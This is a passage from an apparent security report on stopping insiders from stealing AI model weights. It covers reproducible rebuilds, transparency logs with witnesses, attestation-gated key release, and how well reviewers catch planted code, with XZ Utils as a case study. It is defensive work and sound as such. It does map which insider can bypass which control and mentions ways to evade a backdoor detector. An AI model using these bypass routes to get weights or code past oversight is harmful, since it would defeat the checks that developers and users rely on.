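| PyPI | A study of 12,180 popular releases | 15.4% of one tool's rebuilds and 19.1% of another's |

The PyPI figures are probably the closest to machine-learning software, since developers distribute much of it there. They are far below the rate for Nixpkgs, where 98.28% of Python packages reproduced in the April 2023 snapshot, probably because Nix builds everything in an isolated environment that it can recreate, while PyPI's publishers build in many different environments. A developer that builds its Python libraries from source in a fixed environment should therefore get much closer to the Nix rate than one that downloads finished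 packages. But neither figure is specific to the large GPU libraries that serving software depends on.

High reproducibility rates can also fall suddenly. In the June 2020 snapshot, only 6.01% of Nix's Python packages reproduced, because an update to the installation tool pip had changed how it compiled files. Under a *k*-of-*n* rule, a change like that would block nearly every release containing Python code. Developers can limit the risk by fixing the version of every build tool and testing new versions before adopting them.

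Dietrich and colleagues offer a looser comparison, which ignores differences that their tool can show to be harmless. Among rebuilds from equivalent source, it accepts 60.2% of those made by one rebuilding tool and 78.9% of those made by the other. But a host could no longer just compare hashes, and an insider could look for a harmful difference that the comparison ignores. For software that can read model weights, it seems better to fix the build so that the hashes match.

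In the F-Droid study, missing dependencies caused 76% of the failures to build, so an investigator who wants to rebuild a two-year-old release may find that some of its dependencies are no longer available. Developers should rebuild each release when it comes out and keep a copy of everything that went into the build.

Debian has begun to enforce reproducibility. *Bits from the release team* (Gevers, May 2026) announced that Debian would hold back new packages that don't reproduce and existing ones that stop reproducing. Gevers added in a follow-up that maintainers could ask for exceptions. Older packages that have never reproduced can stay for now.

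There is less evidence about rebuilding kernels and firmware. Wiedemann believes openSUSE's kernels are reproducible in theory, before they are signed. OpenWrt, a Linux system for routers, now has a public page of firmware rebuilds, which at least shows that outsiders can check firmware when they have its source.

### Code that the operator can't rebuild

Operators can't rebuild a hardware maker's closed firmware or drivers. A commenter on Weißschuh's 2025 version of the kernel proposal asked how it would handle modules built separately from the kernel, such as NVIDIA's driver. He suggested supplying a list of the modules' hashes when the kernel starts. That would ensure the host loads the approved driver, but nobody outside NVIDIA could confirm that a closed component matched its source.

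Operators have a few partial remedies. They can compare an update's hash with the one other customers received, perhaps through a public log, which would expose a version made for one target. They can avoid closed code where an open alternative exists. A large customer could also ask the manufacturer to let an outside firm rebuild the firmware under a confidentiality agreement. AI developers buy enough accelerators that some manufacturers might agree, but the outside firm would still need the manufacturer's compiler.

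Until that happens, the *k*-of-*n* rule can't cover closed accelerator firmware, and the developer has to approve it by its hash alone.

### One hardened platform or several ordinary ones

SLSA relies on one hardened platform, and none of its seven levels requires a reproducible build. The Reproducible Builds project accepts that any builder may be corrupt and relies on other builders to expose it. The table compares the two approaches by where an insider makes a change.

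| Where the change enters | One platform at Build L3 | *k* of *n* rebuilders |
|---|---|---|
| The finished image | Blocked | Blocked |
| The build, through another build or a shared cache | Blocked, if the platform really meets Build L3 | Blocked, if the rebuilders don't use that cache |
| The build, by the platform's administrator | Not blocked | Blocked, unless *k* rebuilders are corrupt |
| The compiler | Not blocked | Blocked only if rebuilders also check the compiler |
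| The approved source code | Not blocked | Not blocked |

Whether one hardened platform or several ordinary rebuilders is safer depends on how independent the rebuilders are. Suppose an attacker has a 1% chance of taking over the hardened platform and a 10% chance of taking over each of five ordinary rebuilders. By the same formula as for key custodians, a 3-of-5 rule fails 0.86% of the time, so the five rebuilders are slightly safer than the platform. If there is also a 1% chance that the attacker gets hold of an administrator account that controls all five, the rule fails about 1.8% of the time and the hardened platform is safer.

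It is hard to make rebuilders independent of each other inside one company. Five rebuilders may run in the same cloud account, start from the same operating-system image or be managed by the same infrastructure team. A developer could ask its security team to run one rebuilder on another cloud provider and an outside auditor to run a second. But each new rebuilder holds a copy of the serving software's source code, which the developer may want to keep secret, and anyone who steals that copy can search it for weaknesses.

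Rebuilding seems to need only modest computing time. Malka and colleagues' builds took a total of 14,296 hours and averaged about 73 seconds each, although a large serving image would take much longer. The work demands more of engineers' time. Levsen counts 4,347 fixed bugs related to reproducibility in Debian, where volunteers have worked on the problem for over ten years. Urgent fixes also have to wait until enough rebuilders finish.

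Even with more money, rebuilding also can't detect harmful code that is already in the source, because every rebuilder compiles the same code and all the hashes match. The documentation for repro-threshold notes this and links to the XZ Utils backdoor as an example. Rebuilders may also work from different source code than reviewers did, since publishers often release a source archive separately from the repository. In a paper that Reproducible Builds summarises, Li and colleagues tried to match archives to repository versions for 2,984 PyPI packages, and matching by version label failed for 15% of them. Rebuilders should therefore start from the exact version that reviewers approved, identified by its hash.

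Hardening the build platform and rebuilding elsewhere work well together. A good provenance statement records the source version, tools and instructions a rebuilder needs, and a hardened platform gives some protection to components that don't yet reproduce. An AI developer would do best to bring its platform up to Build L3 first, and then require rebuilders to get the same result for the few images that can read the weights.

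### Which insiders rebuilding stops

Rebuilding restricts the pipeline administrator more than anyone else. If an administrator of the official build platform uses it to produce the altered release, hosts will refuse the image unless *k* rebuilders report the same hash. An administrator of the source repository can't send the rebuilders a different version under the approved hash, and would instead have to get an unreviewed version approved. Either administrator could bypass the rule if allowed to edit the list of rebuilders, lower *k* or add an exemption, so changes to those settings need approval from several people who don't run the pipeline.

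A key custodian who signs an image built elsewhere also fails, because no honest rebuilder will have obtained that image's hash. To succeed, the custodian would also need the signing keys of *k* rebuilders. Rebuilding does not reduce the power that custodians at a hardware manufacturer have over closed firmware.

Rebuilding stops the lone engineer from tampering with the official build, for example through a shared cache, as long as the rebuilders don't use the same cache. An old release with a known weakness still passes, since the rebuilders' statements about it remain true, so hosts also need an anti-rollback counter. Rebuilding does nothing about an approved change containing code that copies the weights, whether the lone engineer got it past a reviewer or a colluding pair approved it themselves, because the image still matches the source and every honest rebuilder will confirm that.

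## Publishing every release and refusing unpublished software

If two colluding insiders approve an altered release, nobody outside their team may ever learn that it existed, since they might need it on only one host for a few hours. An operator can remove that secrecy by listing every release in a record that others can inspect and denying protected data to any software that isn't in the record.

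*Why Should I Trust Your Code?*, a 2023 Microsoft article by Delignat-Lavaud, Fournet and colleagues, uses the example of a chat service to argue for publishing every release. The service's operator, perhaps under pressure from a government, sends one user's requests to a special version that forwards copies to a third party. This version has a valid signature and gives the user the same replies as before. If the user's program requires proof of publication, the operator has to put the special version on the public record. An auditor may then find it at any time, along with signed evidence of who released it.

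The Microsoft researchers don't expect auditors to catch everything in advance. Serious flaws go unnoticed for years in widely used code, and cloud services often update weekly, so users can't wait for someone to review each release. The researchers argue that the risk of eventual exposure will deter people from cheating. That seems right for a company with a reputation to protect, but not for an employee set on stealing the weights.

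### How a transparency log works

A transparency log is a record in which others can detect any altered or removed entry, whereas the administrator of an ordinary database can edit old records without leaving a trace. The log uses a Merkle tree, which combines the hashes of all the entries into a single hash.

Take a log of eight releases. The log operator hashes each entry to get *h*₁ to *h*₈, then hashes neighbouring pairs, and carries on until one hash, the root, remains:

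*h*₁₂ = *H*(*h*₁, *h*₂), *h*₁₂₃₄ = *H*(*h*₁₂, *h*₃₄), root = *H*(*h*₁₂₃₄, *h*₅₆₇₈).

Changing any entry changes the root. The operator signs the root and publishes it.

An inclusion proof shows that a particular release is in the log. For the third release, the proof consists of *h*₄, *h*₁₂ and *h*₅₆₇₈. The verifier computes *h*₃ from the release, combines it with *h*₄ to get *h*₃₄, combines that with *h*₁₂ to get *h*₁₂₃₄, and combines that with *h*₅₆₇₈. If the result equals the signed root, the release is in the log.

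An inclusion proof needs one hash for each level of the tree, and each extra level doubles the number of entries the tree can hold. A tree with 20 levels can hold 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 entries, and a proof for it needs about 20 hashes. At 32 bytes each, those hashes take up 640 bytes, while a full list of the entries' hashes would take up about 34 megabytes. A developer that logged 100 images a day would need almost 29 years to fill the tree.

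A consistency proof shows that a newer version of the log still contains everything in an older one. Suppose a verifier saved the root *h*₁₂₃₄ when the log had four entries. When the log reaches eight entries, the operator sends *h*₅₆₇₈, and the verifier checks that *H*(*h*₁₂₃₄, *h*₅₆₇₈) equals the new root. If the operator had changed or removed one of the first four entries, the check would fail.

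Logging takes little computing time. Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues' prototype can register 1,550 entries a second. It returns a receipt that contains the inclusion proof and the signed root, and the operator can ship this receipt with the image. A receipt can also prove that the release was still the latest when the log issued the receipt. A verifier that requires a receipt less than a day old will therefore reject a release within a day of its replacement, which limits rollback.

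Web browsers rely on logs of website certificates, but Sachde points out that they don't check that every certificate a log's operator has promised to include appears in the log. They trust the operators to keep their promises, and require promises from two logs in case one operator doesn't. A service that guards model weights should require an inclusion proof instead of a promise.

### Witnesses

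A dishonest log operator can defeat both proofs by keeping two trees. The operator shows the tree containing the altered release only to the host that will run that release, and shows the other tree to auditors. Each tree is consistent with its own earlier versions, so neither the host nor the auditors detect anything wrong.

Witnesses prevent this. A witness is an independent party that remembers the last root it signed and signs a new one only after checking a consistency proof between them. Hosts and auditors then accept a root only if at least *k* of *n* witnesses have signed it. An honest witness will sign roots from only one of the two trees, but a corrupt witness will sign both. With *f* corrupt witnesses, the operator can collect at most *n* + *f* signatures across the two trees and needs 2*k*, so the rule is safe if

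2*k* > *n* + *f*.

Three witnesses with *k* = 2 can't tolerate one corrupt member, because the operator needs four signatures and can get four. Adding a fourth witness and raising *k* to 3 fixes this, since the operator then needs six signatures and can get only five. Witnesses do far less work than rebuilders and don't need to see source code, so a developer should find it easier to recruit them from outside the company.

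Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, does similar work for WhatsApp's log of its users' public encryption keys. WhatsApp publishes the log in numbered stages. Cloudflare checks that the numbers are consecutive and that each stage has a unique hash, then signs the stage, so that everyone sees the same history.

### Connecting the log to a running host

A log shows which releases the operator has published, but a host could still be running something else. Hardware attestation makes it possible to check the host's software against the log. The processor holds a private key that its manufacturer installed, and the manufacturer certifies the matching public key. When a protected environment starts, the hardware measures the software in it. That software can then have the hardware sign a report containing the measurements and a short message, usually a public key that the software has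 just created.

Someone who verifies the report learns that a genuine chip started this exact software, and that the software holds the private key matching the public key in the message. The report doesn't establish that the software is safe, and the measurements stay the same if an attacker exploits a bug after the software starts. An attacker who extracts the chip's own key can sign reports with any measurements.

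### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 to run AI models that are too large for its phones and computers. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes how a user's device decides whether to trust a server:

1. Apple publishes the measurements of all code that will run on the servers in an append-only transparency log.
2. A server starts that software. Its hardware loads a list of permitted programs that Apple has signed for that particular server, and nobody can add to the list while the server runs. There is no remote shell.
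3. The server sends the device an attestation with its measurements and a public key. The matching private key can't leave the server's security chip.
4. The device checks the server's certificate and looks for a release in the log with the same measurements.
5. If it finds one, it encrypts the request so that only servers that passed these checks can decrypt it. Otherwise it sends that server nothing.
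6. Apple publishes the full software image within 90 days of the log entry, or when an update replaces it if that is sooner. Researchers can compare the image with the log.

Users' devices refuse to send requests to a server running unlogged software, so an Apple employee who put such software on a server would receive no requests to read unless they also changed the software on users' devices. Apple has released the source code of the program that does this check, along with some other components.

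Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* explains that anyone with a suitable Mac can download a published release, run it in a virtual machine and verify that the log is consistent. Apple offers up to $100,000 for getting a server to run code missing from its attestation, and up to $1 million for a remote attack that takes full control of a server.

In June 2026 Apple and Google announced that Private Cloud Compute would also run on Google's servers with NVIDIA GPUs. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes two added protections for hardware that Apple doesn't own. Apple keeps a second append-only log that lists every machine in the fleet. For components that could leak user data, attestation also relies on at least two roots of trust from independent vendors, so stealing one vendor's key isn't enough to forge it. Apple alone still approves the software. Google Cloud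 says the two companies made the host software open source.

### Google's and Meta's versions

According to Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025), the company publishes the hash of each Private AI Compute server program in a ledger before the program handles any requests. The user's phone checks that the server can use a particular secret key, which Google provides only to servers that match its internal list of approved software. The phone doesn't look up the server's measurements in the ledger. Google plans to let outside experts inspect the attestation evidence in a later release.

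Google hired the security company NCC Group to examine the design. Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues (2025), in *Private AI Compute in the Cloud*, explain that the secret key stays in a Google service called Keystore, which uses it on a server's behalf only if Borg Prime has confirmed the server's attestation. A corrupted Borg Prime could therefore approve a modified server that copied users' data elsewhere. Anderson and colleagues conclude that no single insider could do this, only Google "as a whole organization". That conclusion depends on Google's internal procedures, which users can't observe.

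Meta's Private Processing runs AI features for WhatsApp. Meta's *Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* (2025) describes a check that the user's device makes against a third-party ledger. The third party is Cloudflare, which records hashes of code before it runs in production, according to PPC Land's *Meta's WhatsApp Incognito Chat puts AI conversations in a black box*. Outsiders can audit the entries for programs, revoked items and authorised hosts, but the entries for models and system prompts are private. The Hacker News' *WhatsApp Launches Private Processing* (2025) reported that Meta has also promised to publish the program images for researchers.

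| | Apple | Google | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who keeps the log | Apple | Google | Cloudflare |
| What the company publishes | Measurements, full images and some source code | Hashes of server programs | Hashes, with a promise of images |
| Who can inspect the software | Anyone with a suitable Mac | Auditors whom Google admits | Auditors, and researchers once they have the images |
| What refuses unlisted software | The user's device | Google's own servers | The user's device |

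Meta's arrangement looks the best in principle, since Cloudflare keeps the log and an insider at Meta can't edit it. But an audit by the security company Trail of Bits found serious weaknesses in how Meta used it. Outsiders couldn't reproduce the images, which made them harder to review. The system also didn't enforce the separation between log entries for different components, so it could presumably have accepted an image logged for one purpose in place of another. Entries didn't expire either, which could help someone reuse an old release.

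The auditors also found that Meta's attestation checks weren't tied to Meta's own machines, and rated this as high severity. A genuine chip in someone else's building could pass the checks, and a person with physical access to a chip has more ways to attack it. Apple's log of machines addresses this problem directly.

### Sigstore

A company that doesn't want to build its own log can use Sigstore, a free public service for signing software. To sign a release with Sigstore, a developer logs in with an account, creates a temporary key and receives a certificate connecting that key to the account. Sigstore's *Fulcio* gives the certificate's lifetime as 10 minutes. The developer can delete the key after signing the release, so there is no long-lived key to steal.

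The signature still has to work years after the certificate expires. Ali and Goundan explain in *It's ten o'clock, do you know where your private keys are?* that a trusted timestamp solves this by proving that the developer signed while the certificate was valid. Sigstore records signatures in a transparency log called Rekor and certificates in a separate log. Under Sigstore's *Security Model*, users' software should reject any certificate missing from the certificate log.

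An attacker who takes over the account can still get a genuine certificate. The TanStack attackers needed only a short-lived identity token from a build machine. The logs would contain a signature that nobody at the company intended to make, but someone has to look for it. Sigstore's *Threat Model* advises users to monitor the logs for uses of their own identity.

Tinfoil (2025), a company that runs AI models in protected environments, uses Sigstore much as Apple uses its own log. It publishes its source code, and the automated build records the measurements, together with the source version and build tools, in Sigstore's log. Tinfoil's users still have to trust that build, and the company is working to make it reproducible.

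### Releasing the key to the weights

Apple, Google and Meta designed these systems to protect users' data, but *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* argues that the same defences can protect a developer's weights. If the weights are decrypted only inside the environment that protects users' requests, a thief has to break into that environment to steal them.

The party that refuses has to change, though. A user's device can withhold a request, but it doesn't have the weights. For weights, the refusal has to come from the service that holds the decryption key. Pattern Labs and Anthropic give a reference design, which works like this with a log added:

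1. The developer encrypts the weights with a data key. It then encrypts the data key with a second key that never leaves the key service. The encrypted weights can sit in ordinary storage.
2. A host starts the serving program in a protected environment, and the program creates a temporary pair of keys.
3. The hardware signs an attestation containing the program's measurements and the temporary public key.
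4. The program sends the attestation and the encrypted data key to the key service.
5. The service verifies the attestation and looks for the measurements on its list of approved software. It also checks the inclusion proof and the witnesses' signatures.
6. If everything passes, the service decrypts the data key, encrypts it again with the temporary public key and sends it back.
7. The program recovers the data key and decrypts the weights inside the protected environment.

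Because the attestation includes the temporary public key, an attacker on the network can't substitute their own key. Replaying an old attestation doesn't help them either, since only the program that created the temporary keys can read the reply. If an insider starts the altered release on a host and the release's measurements aren't on the list, it gets only encrypted weights.

The key service can't take back a data key once it has sent it. Removing a release from the list stops hosts from loading the weights with that release, but hosts already running it keep their copy until someone shuts them down. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also suggest logging every use of the key service and, for especially dangerous models, keeping it offline except when a host needs to load the weights.

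These measures don't protect an unencrypted copy of the weights stored elsewhere. Developers usually finish training a model outside a protected environment, so an unencrypted copy exists before anyone encrypts it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend destroying that copy once the encrypted version is ready, or training inside a protected environment from the start.

### Who controls the approved list

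The key service sends the data key only if the measurement in an attestation is on the list of approved measurements. An insider who can edit that list alone needs only to add the measurement of the altered release. The hardware then correctly reports that measurement, and the release receives the key without anyone forging a signature or breaking into a chip.

Where the key service runs determines who has that power. Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three locations:

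| Where the key service runs | Advantage | Who could still obtain the key |
|---|---|---|
| The cloud provider's standard service | Convenient, and may already support attestation | The provider, or anyone who controls the developer's administrator account |
| A machine that the developer runs | The provider can't edit the list | Whoever administers that machine |
| Inside the protected environment | The key never leaves it | Whoever can approve new code or rules for it |

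They write that using the developer's own machine eliminates the risk of an attacker editing the policy. That holds for an attacker in the cloud account, but the machine's administrators could still edit the policy. They interpret the top two of the five security levels that RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* sets out for AI developers as effectively requiring the service to run inside the protected environment.

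A developer can make the list harder to misuse by requiring several custodians to sign each change and recording it in the log. The developer could also have software generate the list, adding a measurement only if it has valid provenance, enough matching rebuilds and a log entry. Changes to the software's rules would still need the custodians' signatures.

Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues apply this idea to their own log. A group of members votes on important decisions, such as changes to the log's security rules, and the log records every update to its own code. An AI developer could give one of the votes to an outside organisation, so that the developer's staff couldn't change the list in secret.

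Intel's *What's New* describes a service that checks attestations from Google's cloud independently of Google. The key service can rely on the result, which protects a developer from a cloud provider that lies about its hosts. But the developer still chooses which measurements to accept, so an insider who controls that list gains just as much as without the check.

### Publishing hashes without the source

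AI developers may not want to publish the software that serves their models, partly because it may reveal techniques that make the models cheaper to run. A developer could publish only hashes of the software, which don't reveal how it works.

Hashes alone would still expose some bad releases. The key custodian might sign an image that didn't come from the official pipeline and log it so that the key service will accept it. A simple program that compared the log with the pipeline's records every few minutes could find that the entry has no matching build. The hashes would also show whether one host had received a different version from the rest and give investigators a permanent record.

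They wouldn't expose a release that two insiders had approved, because the pipeline's records would show it as approved. To catch it, someone would have to read the code or take the image apart. Researchers can do this with Apple's images, and they have a personal reason to, since the servers may handle their own messages. Fewer outsiders would spend weeks looking for code that steals an AI developer's model weights, though rewards like Apple's might attract some.

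Pattern Labs and Anthropic propose a way to publish more, which is to make the program that decrypts the weights a generic loader, with no secrets in it and no details of any particular model. A developer could open the loader's source to everyone, or share it only with the cloud provider, and wouldn't need to change it often. But the developers of the largest models probably tune their serving code closely to each model, and any of that code that runs alongside the decrypted weights can copy them too.

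### Private logs and outside auditors

A developer could keep the log private and let a few outside organisations read it. The design by Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues allows for software that isn't public. Their log can refuse an entry unless the developer has put the source code and the image in storage that auditors can read and the developer doesn't control. The developer then can't delete the evidence after a theft.

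Witnesses matter even more for private logs than for public ones, because fewer people compare their views of the log. A private log adds little protection if the pipeline's administrators run it without an outside witness. Google tracks valid images for Private AI Compute in an internal transparency log, and NCC Group's review covered the cryptography behind it.

Outside auditors can study a system in depth, but not as fast as developers release software. NCC Group's work on Private AI Compute took ten consultants 100 person-days, spread over several months. At that rate, auditing every weekly release would require a large permanent staff. Audits of procedures are cheaper and cover longer periods. Apple (2026) reports that the accounting firm Ernst & Young examined Apple's controls over how it sets up its Private Cloud Compute servers, covering the year to April 2026. That kind of audit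 can find that one person could edit a list alone, but it's unlikely to find a few harmful lines of code in an approved change.

For model weights, the best division of labour is probably for outside witnesses to sign every root, software to compare every entry with the build records, and auditors to concentrate on the small programs that handle the key and the decrypted weights. A harmful release may still run before auditors examine it, unless the key service waits for their review.

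### What publication changes for each insider

The lone engineer can no longer read the weights with an unlisted image, even if they start it on a host. An old release won't give them access either if the key service requires a recent receipt or the operator has removed that release from the approved list. But if the engineer gets a harmful change past a reviewer, the resulting release enters the log normally and receives the key.

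A colluding pair can also get their release logged and approved in the usual way, but this leaves a record they can't erase, and anyone with access to the source can trace the change to them. If the pair have authority over the approved list and two people are enough to change it, they can approve an image directly. The developer should therefore give that authority to people who don't write or review the serving software.

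A pipeline administrator can no longer give one host a secret version, because they have to log it and rebuilders who check the entry will get a different hash. The administrator can avoid this only by also controlling the key service or its list. Controlling the log isn't enough if the key service requires signatures from independent witnesses.

What a key custodian can do depends on which key they hold. The key that signs images no longer gives access to the weights by itself, because the image must also be in the log and on the approved list. The log's signing key is of little use without corrupt witnesses. A custodian who could extract the weight-decryption key from its service would need only a copy of the encrypted weights, not an altered release. A custodian at a chip maker who could sign false attestations could make any software appear to be an approved release, unless the key service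 also required an attestation from a second vendor.

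## Whether reviewers catch deliberately malicious changes

All the controls described so far let a harmful change through once a second person approves it, so a lone engineer's chance of stealing the weights depends largely on whether the reviewer notices that the change is harmful.

Review can fail because the change deceives a careful reader, because the reviewer approves it without reading, or because the reviewer is an accomplice. The probability of catching a harmful change is therefore a product:

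*D* = (1 − *a*) × *r* × *n*.

Here *a* is the probability that the reviewer is an accomplice, *r* is the probability that an honest reviewer reads the change carefully, and *n* is the probability that a careful reader notices the harm. If either *r* or *n* is low, *D* is low, even if the other is high.

For a colluding pair who review each other's work, *a* is 1 and *D* is zero. An operator can lower *a* by not letting authors choose their reviewers. If software picks at random from nine qualified colleagues and one of them is an accomplice, the accomplice gets the change one time in nine. The software also has to keep the same reviewer when an author withdraws a change and resubmits it. Otherwise, the author can keep resubmitting until the software picks the accomplice.

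### How often careful readers notice a flaw

Most of the experimental evidence is about *n*. In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021) asked 146 people, most of them working developers, to review about 140 lines of code for managing employees' holidays. The code failed to check what users typed in. In one version, this allowed SQL injection, a well-known attack in which someone enters database commands in place of ordinary text. In the other, a user could benefit by entering a negative number. The participants didn't know the study was about security.

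| Result | SQL injection (80 reviewers) | Negative number (66 reviewers) |
|---|---|---|
| Found in the first review | 52 (65%) | 14 (21%) |
| Found only after a warning | 13 (16%) | 7 (11%) |
| Never found | 15 (19%) | 45 (68%) |

Both flaws had the same cause and needed much the same fix, but reviewers were three times as likely to find the famous one. They learned from the warning that the change contained a vulnerability, but not what it was. Several who then found the flaw said they had been checking for good programming practice the first time.

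These rates may be too high for everyday review, since the researchers excluded anyone who skipped or skimmed the task. They may also be too low for a team that knows its code, because the participants had never seen the program and their only reward was a $5 donation to charity.

In a later experiment, *Less is More* (2022), 37% of about 150 developers found one planted vulnerability and 53% found another. Developers who were told to focus on security were eight times as likely to detect a vulnerability. That is probably a ratio of odds, which exaggerates the difference. By the same measure, SQL injection was seven times as likely to be found in the 2021 experiment. Still, the effect seems large, and an instruction is easy to give. An AI developer could tell reviewers of its serving software to look specifically for ways the weights could leave the host. But participants in an experiment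 get the instruction once, and reviewers who see it on every change and almost never find anything will probably stop noticing it.

Braz and colleagues also cite an experiment by Edmundson and colleagues (2013), who hired 30 developers to review a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities. Nobody found all seven, and more experienced developers weren't necessarily better. Developers who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones, so a company that wants reviewers to catch more has to accept some time wasted on false reports.

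Adding reviewers helps if they miss flaws independently. If each careful reviewer has probability *n* of catching a flaw, the chance that all *k* reviewers miss it is (1 − *n*)^*k*. At the 65% rate, three reviewers would catch the flaw about 96% of the time. At 21%, it would take ten reviewers to get above 90%. *Software Security during Modern Code Review* (2022) mentions earlier research that called manual review potentially impractical for this reason. Even ten may be too few, because a flaw that fools one reviewer is likely to fool the next for the same reason.

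Records from real projects can't easily supply the missing detection rate. *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?* (2021) compares 516 reviews in Google's Chromium OS project that caught a security defect with 374 that missed one. The researchers chose how many of each to sample, so the 58% that caught a defect is not a success rate. Other field studies conflict. Braz and colleagues cite several that link review to fewer security problems, including one covering more than 3,000 open-source projects. They also cite a study of Chromium, the project behind Google's browser, that contradicts the claim that more reviews and reviewers help.

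### Flaws that someone planted

All of these flaws were honest mistakes or imitations of them. An insider can choose what to change and when to submit it, and can revise the change until it looks innocent. So reviewers probably catch deliberate flaws less often than accidental ones of similar size and type.

Stealing weights may require a more visible change, though. The reviewers in the 2021 experiment had to notice a missing check, whereas code that copies the weights has to include lines that read them and send them somewhere. In a small program with one narrow job, a reviewer has a fair chance of questioning those lines. The insider could instead plant a small weakness to exploit later, which would resemble the flaws in the experiments much more closely.

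To test whether reviewers would catch deliberately bad code, researchers at the University of Minnesota sent five patches to Linux kernel developers under false identities in August 2020, according to an official timeline that kernel developer Pavel Machek quoted on the project's mailing list. They called these "hypocrite commits", and their paper's title mentioned stealthily introducing vulnerabilities. The Linux Foundation's Technical Advisory Board then reviewed the university's contributions. TechRadar's *Linux review board says rogue researchers did not successfully insert buggy patches* reports that none of the buggy code had reached the main version of the kernel.

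Neither side's account gives a usable detection rate. Even if reviewers had stopped all five patches, their miss rate could still be 45%, because reviewers with that rate would stop five in a row about one time in twenty.

The researchers hadn't asked the kernel developers for consent. A group of security professionals and academics wrote to the conference that had accepted the paper, complaining that the work experimented on human subjects (*Ethics concerns about paper accepted for publication*). The university apologised for an "inappropriately designed" project in its *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering confirming Linux Technical Advisory Board findings* (2021). Readers commenting on LWN's *The TAB report on the UMN affair* (2021) disagreed about how serious the breach was. One argued that a real attacker would never have published a paper, and that probably nobody would have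 spotted the patches.

Software may be better than people at catching some malicious changes. *Not In My Git Yard* (Kokkonis, Marcozzi and Zacchiroli, 2026) tested a tool called Lily, which runs each new version of a program on automatically generated inputs for ten minutes. It raises an alarm if the program does something that the old version didn't do and that is unusual for the new one. Lily detected 90% of backdoors in individual changes and 83% of those in full releases, with false alarms on 0.2% of safe changes and 4.3% of safe releases.

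Those are good numbers, but the test for individual changes included only 13 backdoored ones. Kokkonis and colleagues also describe strategies for evading Lily, which they think would take substantial effort and expose the attacker to more risk. The same rates may not hold for model-serving software, which constantly handles large amounts of data and network traffic. It would still be worth trying there, because a program that checks behaviour treats every change the same way, no matter how many there are or who wrote them.

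### XZ Utils

In early 2024, after patiently building a good reputation, someone using the name Jia Tan added a backdoor to XZ Utils, a free compression library that many Linux systems include. Lins, Mayrhofer and colleagues (2024) explain in *On the critical path to implant backdoors* that the backdoor let an attacker run commands on vulnerable servers through SSH, the standard remote-login tool, without authenticating.

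Jia Tan started with small, useful patches in late 2021. *Towards Socio-Technical Topology-Aware Adaptive Threat Detection in Software Supply Chains* (2025) counts more than 500 patches under that name across several projects. Meanwhile, the lead maintainer, Lasse Collin, came under sustained social pressure, and Jia Tan became a co-maintainer who could change the code directly. *Wolves in the Repository* (2025) reports that Jia Tan also took part in code reviews, argued for adding maintainers and gradually took over managing the community. By January 2024, Jia Tan also controlled the project's website.

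Version 5.6.0, the first release with the backdoor, came out on 24 February. On 4 March the backdoor caused errors in Valgrind, a tool for finding memory problems. The errors could have exposed it, but version 5.6.1 came out five days later with the backdoor still inside. Debian went back to an older version on 28 March, 33 days after the first bad release, and Red Hat confirmed the next day that Fedora had shipped the backdoor. Kokkonis and colleagues attribute the discovery to performance anomalies, which means that neither a code reviewer nor a security check found it.

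Several controls in this field would have made little difference. Jia Tan was authorized to make releases, so guarding the signing key more carefully wouldn't have helped. A transparency log would only have recorded releases that were already public. A company that waited a few days before accepting new versions would still have installed the backdoor, although one that waited five weeks would have avoided it.

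*Federated Trust for Embodied Robot Capability Marketplaces* (2026) points out that XZ Utils didn't require several parties to sign off on a release. If two of three key holders had needed to approve each release, Jia Tan would have had to compromise another key holder or get one to approve it. But Jia Tan had spent two years earning people's trust, so another key holder might have approved the release after a quick look.

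Rebuilding could also have helped, depending on which files it started from. The release files that Linux distributors downloaded differed from the public repository. Anyone who rebuilt from the release files would have reproduced the backdoored library and reported a match. Comparing the release files with the repository would have revealed the difference, though someone would still have had to investigate it. XZ Utils is not among the three real incidents that Kokkonis and colleagues say Lily would likely have prevented.

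The XZ case applies only partly to an AI developer. An employer knows its engineers' real names and can interview them, while nobody in the XZ project needed to know who Jia Tan was. An AI developer would also normally have more than one or two people maintaining its serving software. Still, an engineer who does good work for two years will gain authority and face less suspicious reviewers, which is how companies are supposed to work. The developer can't respond by distrusting its best people, but it can require the same review for everyone's changes, regardless of seniority.

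### Reviewers who don't read

A rule that requires approval does not directly affect *r*, the chance that the reviewer reads the change. The best recent evidence is from *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), which studied 802 developers at a software company that set out in June 2025 to double its output with AI. The study analysed 196,212 pull requests (proposed code changes) from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end of that period, the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as written by AI.

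The number of changes grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so there were about twice as many changes per reviewer. The share of changes that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that a human reviewer commented on fell from about 39% to 21%. The share approved without a comment stayed at around half.

A reviewer may read a change carefully and approve it without comment, so these figures give only a rough range for *r*. The table combines them with the detection rates from the 2021 experiment and assumes that no reviewer is an accomplice.

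| Which changes people read with care | *D* for a well-known flaw | *D* for a less familiar flaw |
|---|---|---|
| All of them | 65% | 21% |
| The 68% that a human reviewed | 44% | 14% |
| The 21% on which a human commented | 14% | 4% |

A developer that enforces two-party review would rule out the 32% of changes that no human reviewed, but its reviewers could still approve many changes without comment. If the flaw is unfamiliar to reviewers, a lone engineer has a good chance of getting it past even a perfectly diligent one.

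He and colleagues found no rise in the share of changes that developers later reversed, and took this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. The finding is reassuring about ordinary bugs but offers almost no reassurance about theft, because code can quietly copy data without breaking anything, and developers have little reason to reverse a change that seems to work.

This was one company, unusually keen on AI, and AI developers may review their most sensitive code much more strictly. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) looked at public repositories belonging to 224 organisations that work on AI. Someone other than the author had formally reviewed about 80% of changes with no sign of AI use, and this barely changed over the period. For changes with signs of AI use, the rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower, but that gap disappeared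 when the analysis weighted the results by contributor. The rate was lowest for contributors the paper calls fleet operators (apparently people who run many AI agents at once). Humans reviewed under 30% of their changes, down from about 50% in early 2024.

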